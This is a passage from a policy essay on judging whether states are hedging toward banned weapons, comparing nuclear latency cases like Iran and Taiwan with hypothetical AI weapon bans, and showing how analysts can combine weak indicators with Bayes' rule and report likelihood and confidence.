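Taiwan had far less equipment than Japan but a much more explicit aim. Levite and Dalton report that Taiwanese officials named threshold status as their goal early in their programme of the 1970s and 1980s. Taiwan had a research reactor from Canada and worked on separating plutonium. The United States pressed it to stop in the 1970s, and forced it to close the reactor in 1988 after a senior nuclear official defected. Switzer's account of Narang, however, places Taiwan among the states that could get a bomb only by hiding the work. The same programme can therefore count as an option in one study and as an attempt in another. An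 outsider who discovers secret plutonium work cannot tell whether the officials in charge mean to stop before building a bomb, and the United States acted without knowing.

Iran advertised its option to build a nuclear weapon while denying that it wanted one. In 2005 its former president Hashemi Rafsanjani told an American researcher that Iran needed only to enrich uranium and master the fuel cycle, because "our neighbours will be able to draw the proper conclusions". In 2011 the American director of national intelligence, James Clapper, gave the Senate a more useful answer than yes or no when he said that Iran was keeping the option open but that he did not know whether it would eventually decide to build weapons.

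*Iran's Nuclear Programme* tested for hedging by asking whether Iran's technical work exceeded its civil needs, how its leaders described the programme at home, and whether they were using diplomacy to gain time. It concluded that Iran was hedging "by default" as much as by design. After the programme became public in 2002, the government defended it as a matter of national rights and pride, which made it politically damaging to surrender the technology or to admit to wanting a bomb. In 2009 Iran agreed in principle to send much of its enriched uranium abroad in exchange for reactor fuel, then withdrew after President Ahmadinejad's rivals attacked the deal. An analyst who assumed that a single strategist directed Iran's conduct might have read that reversal as deception, although much of it was due to domestic politics.

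By 2025 Iran's nuclear programme was so advanced that technical evidence could no longer settle its purpose, and American estimates of the danger rested mainly on judgements of what Iran's leaders wanted. In 2012 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had publicly drawn a red line at 20 percent uranium enrichment. Iran went well past it, but Israel held back for years. Israel attacked in June 2025, apparently after concluding that Iran was moving from being able to build a weapon towards building one, and the United States joined in. The two countries began a broader war against Iran in February 2026.

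The attacks show that ambiguity can be dangerous. Iran was close enough to a weapon to frighten its enemies but had none to deter them. The attacks do not show that Iran had decided to build one, since a state that fears such a decision may strike before its rival makes it. Levite and Dalton suggest that Iran's leaders could reasonably conclude that stopping short of a weapon had left them exposed, especially compared with North Korea. Iran's experience might deter other states from hedging or persuade them to build a weapon.

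### How far the analogy holds for AI

For a hypothetical ban on one class of AI weapon, each of the five nuclear attributes has a rough equivalent. The ratings in the table are judgements.

| Nuclear attribute | AI equivalent | Value as a sign of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | A capable general model and chips to run it | Very low |
| Weaponisation and integration | Weapon-specific data, fine-tuning, and software linking the model to sensors and controls | Fairly high |
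| Delivery vehicles | Drones and missiles, or access to networks for a cyber weapon | Low |
| Militarisation | Cleared staff, secure networks, trained crews, command procedures | Low to moderate |
| Policy and strategy | Plans and orders for conversion | High, but rarely visible |

Fissile material has the weakest counterpart in AI. Uranium is hard to enrich, and inspectors can weigh it. A company can give an army a copy of a model and keep the original, and an army can download an open model without dealing with a company, as Chinese researchers did to build ChatBIT. Nearly every advanced developer is therefore latent by default, so an analyst cannot infer a particular developer's purpose from its latency.

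Drones and missiles are little better as a sign, since armies own them anyway. Turning a model into a working weapon takes most of the time. In the next table, a state has a good general model, and a treaty bans drones that attack people without human approval. The durations are invented, and the steps are done one after another.

| Step | With no preparation | After two years of permitted drone work |
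|---|---|---|
| Collect and label images of targets | 2 months | Already done |
| Fine-tune the model | 1 week | 1 week |
| Fit it to the drone's computer and controls | 2 months | Already done |
| Test it in the field | 4 months | 1 month |
| Train crews and write procedures | 3 months | 2 weeks |
| **Total** | **About 11 months** | **About 7 weeks** |

Fine-tuning takes a week in both columns, so the model accounts for almost none of the difference. The state saved more than nine months by building a lawful drone that needs a person's approval to fire. If the same software could also fire without approval, conversion might take an afternoon. An army with a lawful AI weapon could reach the threshold of a banned one without doing anything suspicious, whereas a nuclear threshold state has to produce material or components with few peaceful uses.

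Hedging also requires a recognised limit to stop short of. Iran could claim to be on the lawful side of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but no treaty in force bans AI weapons or large training runs, so a state that holds back today may just have other priorities. The political rewards may be smaller too. One nuclear bomb can deter an invasion, but a rival seems unlikely to concede much because an army could remove a human approval step from its drones. If the option brings little political benefit and conversion is easy, a government has less reason to stay at the threshold for long.

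Nuclear and AI options also change differently over time. Enriched uranium lasts, but Levite and Dalton point out that nuclear facilities and expertise deteriorate unless a state pays to maintain them. An AI developer's customers pay to maintain its expertise, and each new commercial model may take less time to convert to a prohibited use. A state's ability to break a ban could therefore grow every year without anyone in its government choosing to increase it.

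A limit on training would leave even less time between latent capability and violation. Every large commercial data centre could exceed the usual limit in the draft superintelligence agreement within hours, so monitors would have to watch what the chips were doing instead of trying to judge which owners were keeping the option open.

Some critics doubt that anyone can measure even nuclear latency. Shaw quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan's view that any general measure of it "is likely to be a chimera", because states differ so much in their technology and politics. The objection is stronger for AI, because nobody has watched a state convert a commercial model into a banned weapon under a treaty. An estimate for one weapon in one country, built step by step as in the drone example, is more defensible than a general latency score for each country.

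### Preparations that would separate hedging from latency

A latent capability can arise without anyone planning it, so a plan for conversion is the clearest evidence of hedging. Such a plan might name the model, the data, the officers who would receive the model and the person who could order the conversion. But armies write plans for many things they never expect to do. The plan also has to concern the banned weapon, since a plan to move a commercial model onto a military network for translation would be ordinary preparation. Outsiders will seldom see such documents without a defector or a stolen archive.

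A contract that reserves computing capacity for the defence ministry in a crisis is relatively easy to find. Its value as evidence depends on the suspected purpose. Fine-tuning needs so few chips that a government keeping that option open would have no reason to reserve a large cluster, so the absence of a reservation doesn't rule it out. A reservation would make more sense if the ministry expected to run thousands of copies of a model at once, but many permitted uses, such as wartime logistics, would need that too.

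Employing staff with security clearances is weak evidence of a capability kept as an option if the company already serves government customers. The evidence is stronger when those staff have no current classified contract to work on, or when their specialities match the banned weapon and nothing the company sells. Keeping skilled people idle is expensive, and a developer that does so is paying to have them ready.

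A rehearsal can reveal more than any of these, because it shows which steps the army expects to take. In a rehearsed transfer, the company would deliver a model to a military command, whose officers would then install and operate it without the company's help. A quick transfer proves little by itself, because the US Department of War's purchasing policy already favours commercial models that it can deploy within 30 days of their public release. A trial in which drones selected and attacked human-shaped targets with the approval step switched off would count as evidence, because it would rehearse the banned function itself.

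Several of these preparations together would show that somebody had spent money to make it easier for a government to decide to break a ban, but not that the government had made that decision.

### What the analyst should report

A yes or no on intent is less useful to a minister than three separate findings: how long conversion would take, which preparations the state has made, and whether there are signs that it has decided to convert. The table gives these findings for Japan, for Iran before the attacks of June 2025, and for the hypothetical state with lawful drones.

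| | Time to convert | Preparations made | Signs of a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Japan** | Probably months; longer if warhead work has not begun | Plutonium, enrichment and separation plants, space rockets | None in public |
| **Iran, early June 2025** | About three to six months for a first device; longer for a deliverable warhead | Uranium close to weapons grade, missiles, earlier warhead research | Disputed: Israel apparently saw movement beyond the threshold |
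| **State with lawful drones** | About seven weeks | Labelled images, fitted software, trained crews | None |

The findings call for different responses. A short conversion time is a reason to watch more closely and to agree on a response in advance, because there may be no time to debate one later. Unusual preparations are a reason to ask the government for an explanation. Signs of a decision would justify much stronger action but are the hardest to establish, so the analyst should present the evidence for them separately and not let a short conversion time make it look more convincing.

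The analyst should give each time estimate as a range and name the longest step, which for the drones is field testing. If the analyst learns that the army has already tested the software operating without human approval, the estimate falls from seven weeks to about three, and the analyst can no longer enter "none" under signs of a decision. If a new commercial model recognises the targets without fine-tuning, the estimate falls by a week even though the government's intentions have not changed.

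## Combining weak indicators into one judgement

An analyst who has examined a programme's chips, contracts, purchases, staff, secrecy and public statements will usually have only weak findings, and a minister will want a single judgement based on them. The analyst can calculate one with Bayes' rule or use methods developed by intelligence agencies that rely mostly on words. With either approach, the judgement can be badly wrong if the analyst counts one fact several times or forgets how uncertain an earlier conclusion was.

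### Bayes' rule in odds

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 2 percent is the same as odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

If the odds that a programme has a prohibited purpose are 1 to 49 and an observation has a likelihood ratio of 7, the new odds are 7 to 49, or 1 to 7. That is a probability of 1 in 8. For each further observation, the analyst multiplies the latest odds by that observation's likelihood ratio.

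Each ratio has to measure only what an observation adds to the earlier ones. If one newspaper reprints another's story, the reprint has a ratio of about 1, however alarming the story is.

### Six indicators at one site

Suppose a treaty bans AI that selects targets for anti-submarine weapons. One of its parties controls the company that runs the hypothetical site, which has 100,000 H100-equivalents. A foreign analyst thinks there is a 2 percent chance that the site is doing banned work, then finds six indicators. All the ratios in the table are invented.

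| Indicator | Likelihood ratio | Probability of banned work so far |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 2.0% |
| More capacity than declared users need | 1.5 | 3.0% |
| A military contract | 1.1 | 3.3% |
| Chips bought through a reseller | 1.3 | 4.2% |
| Sonar recordings and specialist staff | 4 | 14.9% |
| Refusal to let inspectors into one hall | 2 | 25.9% |
| A minister's speech about AI in naval warfare | 1.1 | 27.8% |

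The six ratios multiply to about 18.9, which turns odds of 1 to 49 into roughly 19 to 49, or 28 percent.

The sonar evidence has a ratio of only 4 because the recordings are of ordinary ships, not submarines. The data and the staff share one row because a company that buys sonar recordings will normally hire people who understand them. The refusal has a ratio of 2 because the inspectors asked for unrestricted access, which many innocent operators would also refuse.

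The number of indicators is a poor guide to the strength of a case. Five independent indicators, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, have a combined ratio of only 1.6. A checklist that awarded one point per indicator would give five points to a site with those indicators and one point to a site with only the sonar evidence, although the evidence against the second site is more than twice as strong. It would take 15 independent indicators as weak as the minister's speech to outweigh the sonar evidence.

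### One secret behind three indicators

The 28 percent result assumes that the indicators are independent, but three of them may not be. Suppose the company is building an unreleased video service for a client that insists on secrecy. That project alone would lead it to keep spare capacity for the launch, buy some of its chips through a reseller to hide the project's size from rivals, and refuse visitors access to the hall where the service runs.

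Multiplying the three facts' separate ratios gives 3.9. This assumes that, if the site is innocent, the facts occur together only by chance. The next table shows how a common cause changes the result.

| | Of 100 innocent sites | Of 100 prohibited sites | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity | 60 | 90 | 1.5 |
| Reseller | 30 | 39 | 1.3 |
| Refused hall | 30 | 60 | 2 |
| All three, if they are unrelated | 5.4 | 21.1 | 3.9 |
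| All three, if secrecy links them | 15 | 30 | 2 |

Secrecy makes the three facts more likely to occur together at both kinds of site, but in this example it raises the number of sites that show all three more among innocent sites than among those doing banned work. Using the joint ratio of 2 instead of 3.9 lowers the product for all the evidence from 18.9 to about 9.7, and the probability of banned work from 28 to about 16.5 percent.

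Dependence between indicators can also make a case stronger, which is why Dalton and colleagues ask whether separate nuclear activities fit together as a weapons programme. An AI company might have an innocent reason to hire a torpedo engineer, and another to book time on a naval test range. If almost no innocent company would do both in the same month, the combination has a higher likelihood ratio than the product of the two separate ratios. The analyst therefore has to estimate how often an innocent programme would show both indicators together.

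### The effect of the starting probability

Another analyst might accept every ratio and make the same correction for dependence, but start from 20 percent instead of 2. That analyst would reach a probability of about 71 percent and give a minister the opposite advice.

Moving the starting point from 2 to 20 percent multiplies the odds by about 12, which is more than the combined effect of all six observed indicators, 9.7 after the correction. Historical base rates can narrow the choice of starting point, although they come from nuclear programmes.

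An analyst can also count evidence twice through the starting probability. If the second analyst chose 20 percent partly because the country's technology companies work closely with its navy, that figure already includes the military contract, and the contract should not raise the probability again.

### A contract in the company's favour

Suppose the analyst asks the company why it bought the sonar recordings. The company names a port authority, which confirms that it hired the company before the purchase to monitor whales near a shipping lane. If 60 percent of innocent companies with such recordings could name a customer like this, but only 15 percent of prohibited programmes could arrange one as cover, the confirmation has a ratio of 0.25, which exactly cancels the sonar evidence.

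If the company could not name a customer, the ratio would be 85 percent divided by 40 percent, or about 2.1, and suspicion would rise.

| | Starting from 2% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Six indicators, treated as independent | 28% | 83% |
| Six indicators, corrected for dependence | 16.5% | 71% |
| Corrected, and the port authority confirms the contract | 4.7% | 38% |
| Corrected, and the company names no customer | 30% | 84% |

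The question was worth asking because either answer would change the estimate. An analyst who looks only for incriminating facts can raise the probability but will never learn that the port authority exists. Even with the contract, the more suspicious analyst still puts the chance of banned work above one in three.

### Competing hypotheses

Iraq's aluminium tubes show what can happen when analysts test only one explanation. In 2002 most American intelligence agencies thought Iraq had sought the tubes for uranium centrifuges. The Iraq *Case Study* in Robb and Silberman's WMD Commission report found that the Central Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency reached this conclusion largely because the tubes could be used that way. The tubes were made of the same material and had exactly the same dimensions as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Army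 specialists had advised that the tubes were too precisely made for rockets, but they did not know what precision the Iraqi rocket, or similar Italian and American ones, required.

The agencies also needed to ask how likely Iraq was to order such tubes if it wanted rockets. Iraq had used identical tubes in rockets before.

Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, designed the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to prevent this kind of mistake. An analyst using it lists every plausible explanation across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, then rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each explanation. The analyst prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it, and does not count evidence in favour because it may fit several explanations equally well. The table applies the method to the hypothetical site.

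| Evidence | Banned targeting | Permitted naval work | Secret commercial product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Military contract | Consistent | Consistent | Neutral |
| Reseller | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Sonar data and staff | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Refused hall | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Minister's speech | Consistent | Consistent | Neutral |
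| **Evidence against** | **0** | **1** | **1** |

The table usefully shows that only the reseller and the sonar evidence count against any of the explanations. But it ranks banned targeting first, although the corrected calculation gave it a probability of 16.5 percent. ACH has no step for considering how probable each explanation was before the evidence, so a rare explanation that fits all the evidence will rank above a common one that fits nearly all of it.

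Experiments have found the same weakness. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, gave 50 British intelligence analysts a fictional case and asked which of four tribes a captured man belonged to. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe. Half had just received training in ACH and had to use it.

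| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Considered how well the evidence distinguished the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Chose the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The trained analysts paid more attention to which evidence was useful, but most ignored the base rates, and they were no better at finding the right answer. Only five of the 25 followed the rule to count only the evidence against each tribe. The groups were small, and the problem included exact percentages, which are seldom available in real cases.

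Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, used vaguer evidence. They asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists, using background checks and informants of varying reliability. ACH again gave no advantage on any of several tests of logical consistency. They also describe an earlier experiment in which people using ACH tended to treat two perfectly correlated pieces of evidence as fully independent. Making the overlap more obvious strengthened this tendency. At the hypothetical site, people who made this mistake would probably count the commercial secret three times.

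These results do not show that analysts would do better with Bayes' rule. *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (2020), by Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, compared ACH with a method that breaks Bayes' rule into smaller steps, and neither made people's judgements more accurate. Training may help more. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* (2015), Mandel found that brief instruction made 43 analysts' judgements more consistent with the rule. It used diagrams that divide an imaginary population into groups, much like the tables of 100 sites above. According to Karvetski and Mandel, the share of analysts who consistently chose the option they had rated more probable rose from 53 to 83 percent.

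A sensible compromise is to use the ACH table to list explanations and find the evidence that distinguishes them, then calculate the probabilities separately, because people are better at choosing what to include in a calculation than at doing it in their heads.

### Checking the source of each indicator

The ratio of 4 for the sonar evidence applies only if the analyst is certain that the company has the recordings. It would be correct if, for example, 40 percent of prohibited programmes and 10 percent of innocent ones had such recordings. But suppose the analyst learned of them from one former employee, who would report recordings 80 percent of the time if they existed and 10 percent of the time if they did not. The report would then come from 38 percent of prohibited programmes and 17 percent of innocent ones, which is a ratio of only 2.2. The probability of banned work at the site would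 fall from 16.5 to about 10 percent.

The fall is large because innocent programmes without recordings are common, so even a low rate of false reports produces many false reports. Intelligence agencies partly allow for this by grading a source's reliability separately from the information's credibility. In the code Karvetski and Mandel used in their experiment, A1 means completely credible information from a completely reliable source, and F3 means possibly true information from a source whose reliability nobody can judge.

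American agencies failed to make such checks on Iraq. Almost all their information about its supposed mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The WMD Commission found that CIA analysts gave his reports too much weight because the reports fitted what they already believed. Senior officials knew of serious doubts about him before the war but did not pass them to Colin Powell, who was trying to remove weak claims from his speech to the United Nations. The speech also included claims from another source. Officials had discredited him almost a year earlier, but nobody had recalled his reports.

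Repetition makes a single source look like several. The commission noted that the president's daily briefing could seem to confirm a claim by returning to the same topic day after day, even when all the reports came from one person. Similarly, ten articles about a secret data centre may all rely on one analyst's reading of one satellite image, in which case they should count as one piece of evidence.

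More observation can also be mistaken for more activity. American satellites photographed suspected Iraqi weapons sites more than twice as often in 2002 as in 2001, and covered some ammunition depots not regularly photographed before. Analysts who did not know this took the extra pictures as evidence that Iraq was doing more. An analyst who starts checking a data centre every week instead of every month will likewise see about four times as many lorries, even if the number of deliveries has not changed.

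### Layering in the Iraq estimate

Analysts often have to build one conclusion on another. The WMD Commission called this "layering" when analysts did not carry forward the uncertainty of the earlier conclusion, and found it in the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq, the US intelligence agencies' joint assessment.

The estimate put Iraq's chemical weapons stockpile at up to 500 tonnes. There was little direct evidence of a stockpile, and the figure was based mainly on gaps in Iraq's accounts and its capacity to produce such weapons. The estimate also said that Iraq had made much of the stockpile in the previous year. Analysts inferred this from lorry movements at ammunition depots, which they took to be deliveries of chemical weapons. A review after the war concluded that the movements were unrelated to chemical weapons. The estimate had combined two doubtful claims, about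 the stockpile and the deliveries, into one fairly confident account of growing production.

Layering also spread errors from one subject to another. A senior specialist told the commission that chemical weapons analysts had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq had little chemical weapons activity. Curveball's reports changed their minds, because they reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. His fabrications thus raised confidence that Iraq had both programmes, and a reader comparing the two assessments would have thought they supported each other.

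An AI analyst could easily build a similar chain: the refused hall contains working chips, the chips are training a model, the model uses the sonar recordings, and the model's purpose is to select targets. If each step is 80 percent likely given the steps before it, the chance that all four are true is only 41 percent. An analyst who treats each probable step as a fact before moving to the next will be nearly certain of a conclusion that is more likely false than true.

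Analysts who avoided such chains altogether would have very little to say. The US Senate's intelligence committee, which made the same criticism of the Iraq estimate in 2004, called layering a necessary tool, according to a transcript of its press conference published by Fox News. It objected that policymakers could not see the accumulated uncertainty. The remedy is to record each assumption and recalculate everything that depends on it when it changes. If the former employee withdraws the story about the recordings, analysts have to drop the third and fourth steps too.

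### Red teams

Analysts who have spent months on a case may stop noticing its assumptions. A red team is a group assigned to argue against their conclusion. The WMD Commission supported such teams and wanted them "licensed to be troublesome", but warned that they must be willing to challenge the prevailing view in either direction. It criticised a 1970s exercise, in which an outside "Team B" reviewed the CIA's estimates of Soviet forces, for only taking a harder line.

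For the hypothetical site, a red team might first look for one innocent explanation that covers as many indicators as possible. It could have suggested the secret video service, an explanation that lowered the estimate from 28 to 16.5 percent. It could also argue the other side by asking whether a navy would use a port authority's whale contract as cover, and how anyone would find out.

A red team is of limited use if it starts work when the assessment is almost finished. The commission wanted analysts to test each piece of evidence against alternatives from the beginning. It also found that there had been disagreement within the government. The State Department's intelligence bureau, the Energy Department and the Air Force had all dissented from parts of the Iraq estimate, and their views were at least somewhat closer to the truth than the majority's. Nobody needed to invent a contrary view,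 but readers of the estimate needed to take the existing ones seriously.

### BANE and other Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network handles dependence between indicators more systematically. It is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a table of probabilities for each item. A network for the hypothetical site would include "commercial secret" as an item, with arrows to the spare capacity, the reseller and the refusal. If the analyst then learned of a secret client, the calculation would reduce the weight of all three indicators.

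Elmore built a large network of this kind at Texas A&M University and described it in *Dynamic Agent Based Modeling Using Bayesian Framework for Addressing Intelligence Adaptive Nuclear Nonproliferation Analysis* (2014). The program, BANE, combines the network with a simulation of three kinds of actor. Proliferators seek a weapon or the ability to make one, defenders try to find and obstruct them, and neutral parties, such as companies, may sell them technology. The network connects materials, equipment and knowledge to different routes to a bomb and estimates the probability of technical success on each.

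In the Swedish example, Elmore entered the small quantity of plutonium that Sweden obtained from Britain in 1957, and the probability of success with a plutonium weapon rose to 7.8 percent. Adding the Swedish designers' knowledge of how to compress plutonium with explosives raised it to 29.8 percent. Sweden gave up its plans for a reprocessing plant in 1964 and a reactor in 1970, and the probability never went above 30 percent.

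BANE's percentages estimate whether a state could succeed technically, not whether it wants a weapon. Sweden stopped its programme mainly for political reasons, and Elmore represented this by adding a Swedish leadership that switched off parts of the programme. The network therefore reflected the decision only because Elmore already knew about it. An analyst trying to infer the purpose of an AI programme would most need the estimate of intent that BANE lacks.

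Elmore checked the network against the histories of France, South Africa, Iraq and Sweden, and found that it behaved as expected. This is a useful test of whether the program works as intended, but weak evidence that BANE could predict a new case, because Elmore used the historical record to choose which capabilities to switch on. Elmore acknowledges that the network "cannot ever truly be validated", since there have been too few nuclear programmes to provide reliable statistics.

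Other networks come closer to estimating intention. *Social Modeling in Assessement of a State’s Propensity for Nuclear Proliferation* (Dalton, Whitney and colleagues, 2011) uses social science data to estimate how inclined a state was to seek nuclear weapons. It reports several validation tests, including one with records of countries' nuclear status between 1945 and 2000. Only a handful of the many countries in those records built a bomb, so any such test contains few positive cases. *Probabilistic Model Using Correlates of Sensitive Technologies and Expert Judgement* (White, Coles and Subbaiah, 2016) describes a later network that draws on research into states' locations and political relationships.

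A Bayesian network for AI programmes would have no confirmed cases of prohibited purpose to draw on, so experts would have to supply every probability. The diagram would still help them agree on which indicators share a cause, but the network's output would be no more reliable than their guesses.

### Reporting likelihood and confidence

The analyst then has to communicate the judgement. The 2002 Iraq estimate used terms such as "moderate confidence" without explaining them, according to the National Intelligence University, and Congress responded in 2004 by requiring reviews of how well analysts expressed uncertainty. Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015), sets the current American rules and ties terms to ranges of probability. The right-hand column applies these terms to the hypothetical site.

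| Directive 203's terms | Probability | Result for the site |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | 4.7%, with the port authority's contract |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | 16.5%, corrected for dependence |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | 28%, before the correction |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | 71%, corrected, starting from 20% |
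| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | 83%, uncorrected, starting from 20% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | |

The directive separates likelihood, the probability that something is true, from confidence, which describes how good the evidence and reasoning behind that probability are. A person can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. The directive gives no numerical scale for confidence, and it forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

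It also requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate information from assumptions, consider alternatives and name developments that would change their judgement. Analysts might write that the site is very unlikely to be doing banned work. In a separate sentence, they would explain that their confidence in this judgement is low because the starting probability is an assumption and the sonar evidence comes from one former employee. They would add that submarine recordings would raise the estimate and a confirmed civilian customer would lower it.

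*Iran: Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities*, the US intelligence estimate of November 2007, shows the value of giving each judgement its own level of confidence.

| Judgement | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Iran halted its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003 | High |
| It had not restarted the programme by mid-2007 | Moderate |
| It was at least keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons | Moderate to high |
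| It currently intended to develop nuclear weapons | The agencies did not know |

A single verdict on whether Iran was seeking a bomb would have hidden these differences. The agencies had better evidence about the halt than about what happened afterwards, and they admitted they could not answer the question that mattered most to many readers. The Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council had only moderate confidence that the halt covered Iran's entire weapons programme.

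People misunderstood the estimate despite its careful wording. Public debate focused on the halt, but a footnote defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design and secret uranium work, excluding the enrichment that Iran had declared. Iran was therefore still improving its ability to make material for a bomb, even though its weapons programme, as the estimate defined it, had stopped. A report that an AI company had "halted its targeting programme" could mislead in the same way if the company was still training a general sonar model.

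The estimate also included a moderate-confidence judgement that Iran "probably" would be able to produce enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon between 2010 and 2015. The 2015 directive would not allow a confidence level to be combined with a likelihood term in this way. A reader cannot tell how much of the doubt is about Iran's progress and how much is about the quality of the evidence.

High confidence does not guarantee accuracy. In 2005 US intelligence agencies assessed with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons, but two years later they said they did not know whether it intended to.

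### The objection to false precision

Many analysts distrust calculations like the one for the hypothetical site. A result of 16.5 percent looks like a measurement, even though someone invented every input. A minister may remember the figure and forget the assumptions, and an analyst who wants a particular answer can adjust the ratios to get it.

The critics are right about the decimal place. The analyst should tell the minister "about one in six" and give a range. With a starting probability of 2 percent and a sonar ratio anywhere from 2 to 8, the probability is between 9 and 28 percent. If the starting probability could be as high as 20 percent, the upper end rises to 83 percent.

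But an analyst who writes "unlikely" has also made assumptions about the starting point, the strength of the sonar evidence and the links between the indicators. The word doesn't show them, so a colleague who disagrees has nothing specific to dispute. With numbers, the colleague can object that 4 is too high for recordings of ordinary ships, replace it with 2 and see how much the answer changes. Dhami, Mandel and colleagues, in *Improving Intelligence Analysis with Decision Science*, conclude from the research that the agencies' reliance on verbal probabilities is ineffective, and recommend exploring numerical ones wherever feasible.

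Even a range as wide as 9 to 83 percent shows where more work would help. At this site, uncertainty about the starting probability affects the result much more than uncertainty about the sonar recordings, so the analyst should spend the next week on the country's record of compliance before looking for more recordings. The analyst can make it harder to adjust the ratios to suit a conclusion by writing them down before multiplying them and asking a colleague who does not know the starting probability to estimate them independently.

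## Checking the record and choosing a response

A minister told there is "about one chance in six" of banned work at a site will want to know how often such judgements have been right and how to respond to this one. Researchers have compared old intelligence judgements about nuclear programmes with what later became known.

### How often American estimates were right

The political scientist Alexander Montgomery studied US intelligence on 16 countries suspected of seeking nuclear weapons, from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s. Koch reports in *Weapons grade* that Montgomery found overestimates of nuclear capabilities in nine cases, including Libya, Iran and North Korea. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper that also covered 16 states, found overestimates much more common than underestimates or correct estimates. Montgomery and Adam Mount published a journal article on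 the subject, *Misestimation*, in 2014.

Montgomery mostly blames policy, because analysts' conclusions tended to follow what their government was already doing. In the early 2000s, for example, US warnings about uranium enrichment in North Korea grew more ominous as relations worsened. He still considered the warnings dubious in 2010, but that November North Korea showed American visitors a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges. The warnings may still have been exaggerated when analysts wrote them, but they no longer look plainly wrong.

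Alex Bollfrass, writing for Good Authority, found errors mostly in the other direction. In Cold War archives, American and British estimates were correct well over 90 percent of the time, and since the 1960s underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates. Bollfrass and Montgomery may disagree partly because they counted different things. Montgomery counted countries, so one persistent exaggeration could decide a whole case, while Bollfrass counted individual estimates, which probably included many easy ones.

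Both studies deal largely with how far a programme had progressed. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller 2021) comes closer to the question of purpose because it tests 199 American assessments of whether foreign countries intended to acquire nuclear weapons. Close to 80 percent were correct. The table uses percentages from the paper's online appendix.

| Assessment | Correct in 1957–58 | Correct in 1960–66 |
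|---|---|---|
| The country would seek nuclear weapons | 14 of 32 | 43 of 51 |
| The country would not | 7 of 11 | 92 of 105 |

In the 1950s, analysts who said a country had nuclear ambitions were wrong more often than right. They made this mistake at least twice about each of seven countries, including Canada, Belgium and Japan. Miller attributes analysts' later improvement to learning from these failures. New spy satellites do not explain it well, since they mostly photographed other countries and could not reveal intentions. The accuracy scores leave out 54 assessments that used words such as "could" or "might", which were too vague to test.

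### How well officials judge probabilities

Analysts also need to know whether events they call 75 percent likely happen about 75 percent of the time. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 numerical probability forecasts that a Canadian intelligence unit made over about six years. The analysts were on the correct side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases. Their main fault was excessive caution, especially on difficult and important questions. Raising their 75 percent forecasts to 90 percent would have made them more accurate. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017) found the same combination of accuracy and caution in a larger set of forecasts.

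*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports that a survey of 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 countries found them overconfident. Statements they considered 90 percent likely were true only 57 percent of the time, and statements they considered 10 percent likely were true 32 percent of the time. The officials were especially prone to believing false statements, which in an inspectorate would mean false accusations. Two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence.

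The Canadian analysts were writing reports in their own field, whereas the officials were giving quick answers to a survey. An analyst's careful estimate may therefore deserve more trust than a minister's first impression of the same evidence. But no single correction will suit every agency, because one might need to make its probabilities more extreme and another less extreme. An agency can find out which it needs only by scoring its past judgements, and Mandel and Irwin (2021) report in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most agencies do not do this.

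The Canadian results may also overstate how well analysts can judge a hidden purpose. One of the forecasts was about whether either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months, and observers could usually check the answer after that period. A company's secret purpose may never become public, so analysts who judge it may never learn that they were wrong.

### Civil programmes as predictors

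In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) found that states with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, or to succeed if they did pursue them. This was despite the trained engineers, source of plutonium and cover story for buying sensitive equipment that civil nuclear power gives a state. Miller suggests that energy programmes attract scrutiny from spies and inspectors, and make sanctions more damaging because the state has more to lose.

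More specific help appears to be a better predictor. Brown and Kaplow (2014) studied IAEA technical assistance in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, and Miller lists their work among findings that states receiving the agency's help with the fuel cycle were more likely to seek weapons. A state that already wanted a bomb would have good reason to request such help, so this does not show that the help created the ambition. Hymans (2011) argues that civil nuclear cooperation may often hamper a developing country's capacity to build weapons.

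The existence of a nuclear energy programme has a likelihood ratio close to 1, while fuel-cycle assistance has a somewhat higher one. Similarly, help with a specialised military AI task is probably more informative than the existence of a large AI industry.

### The base rates these records support

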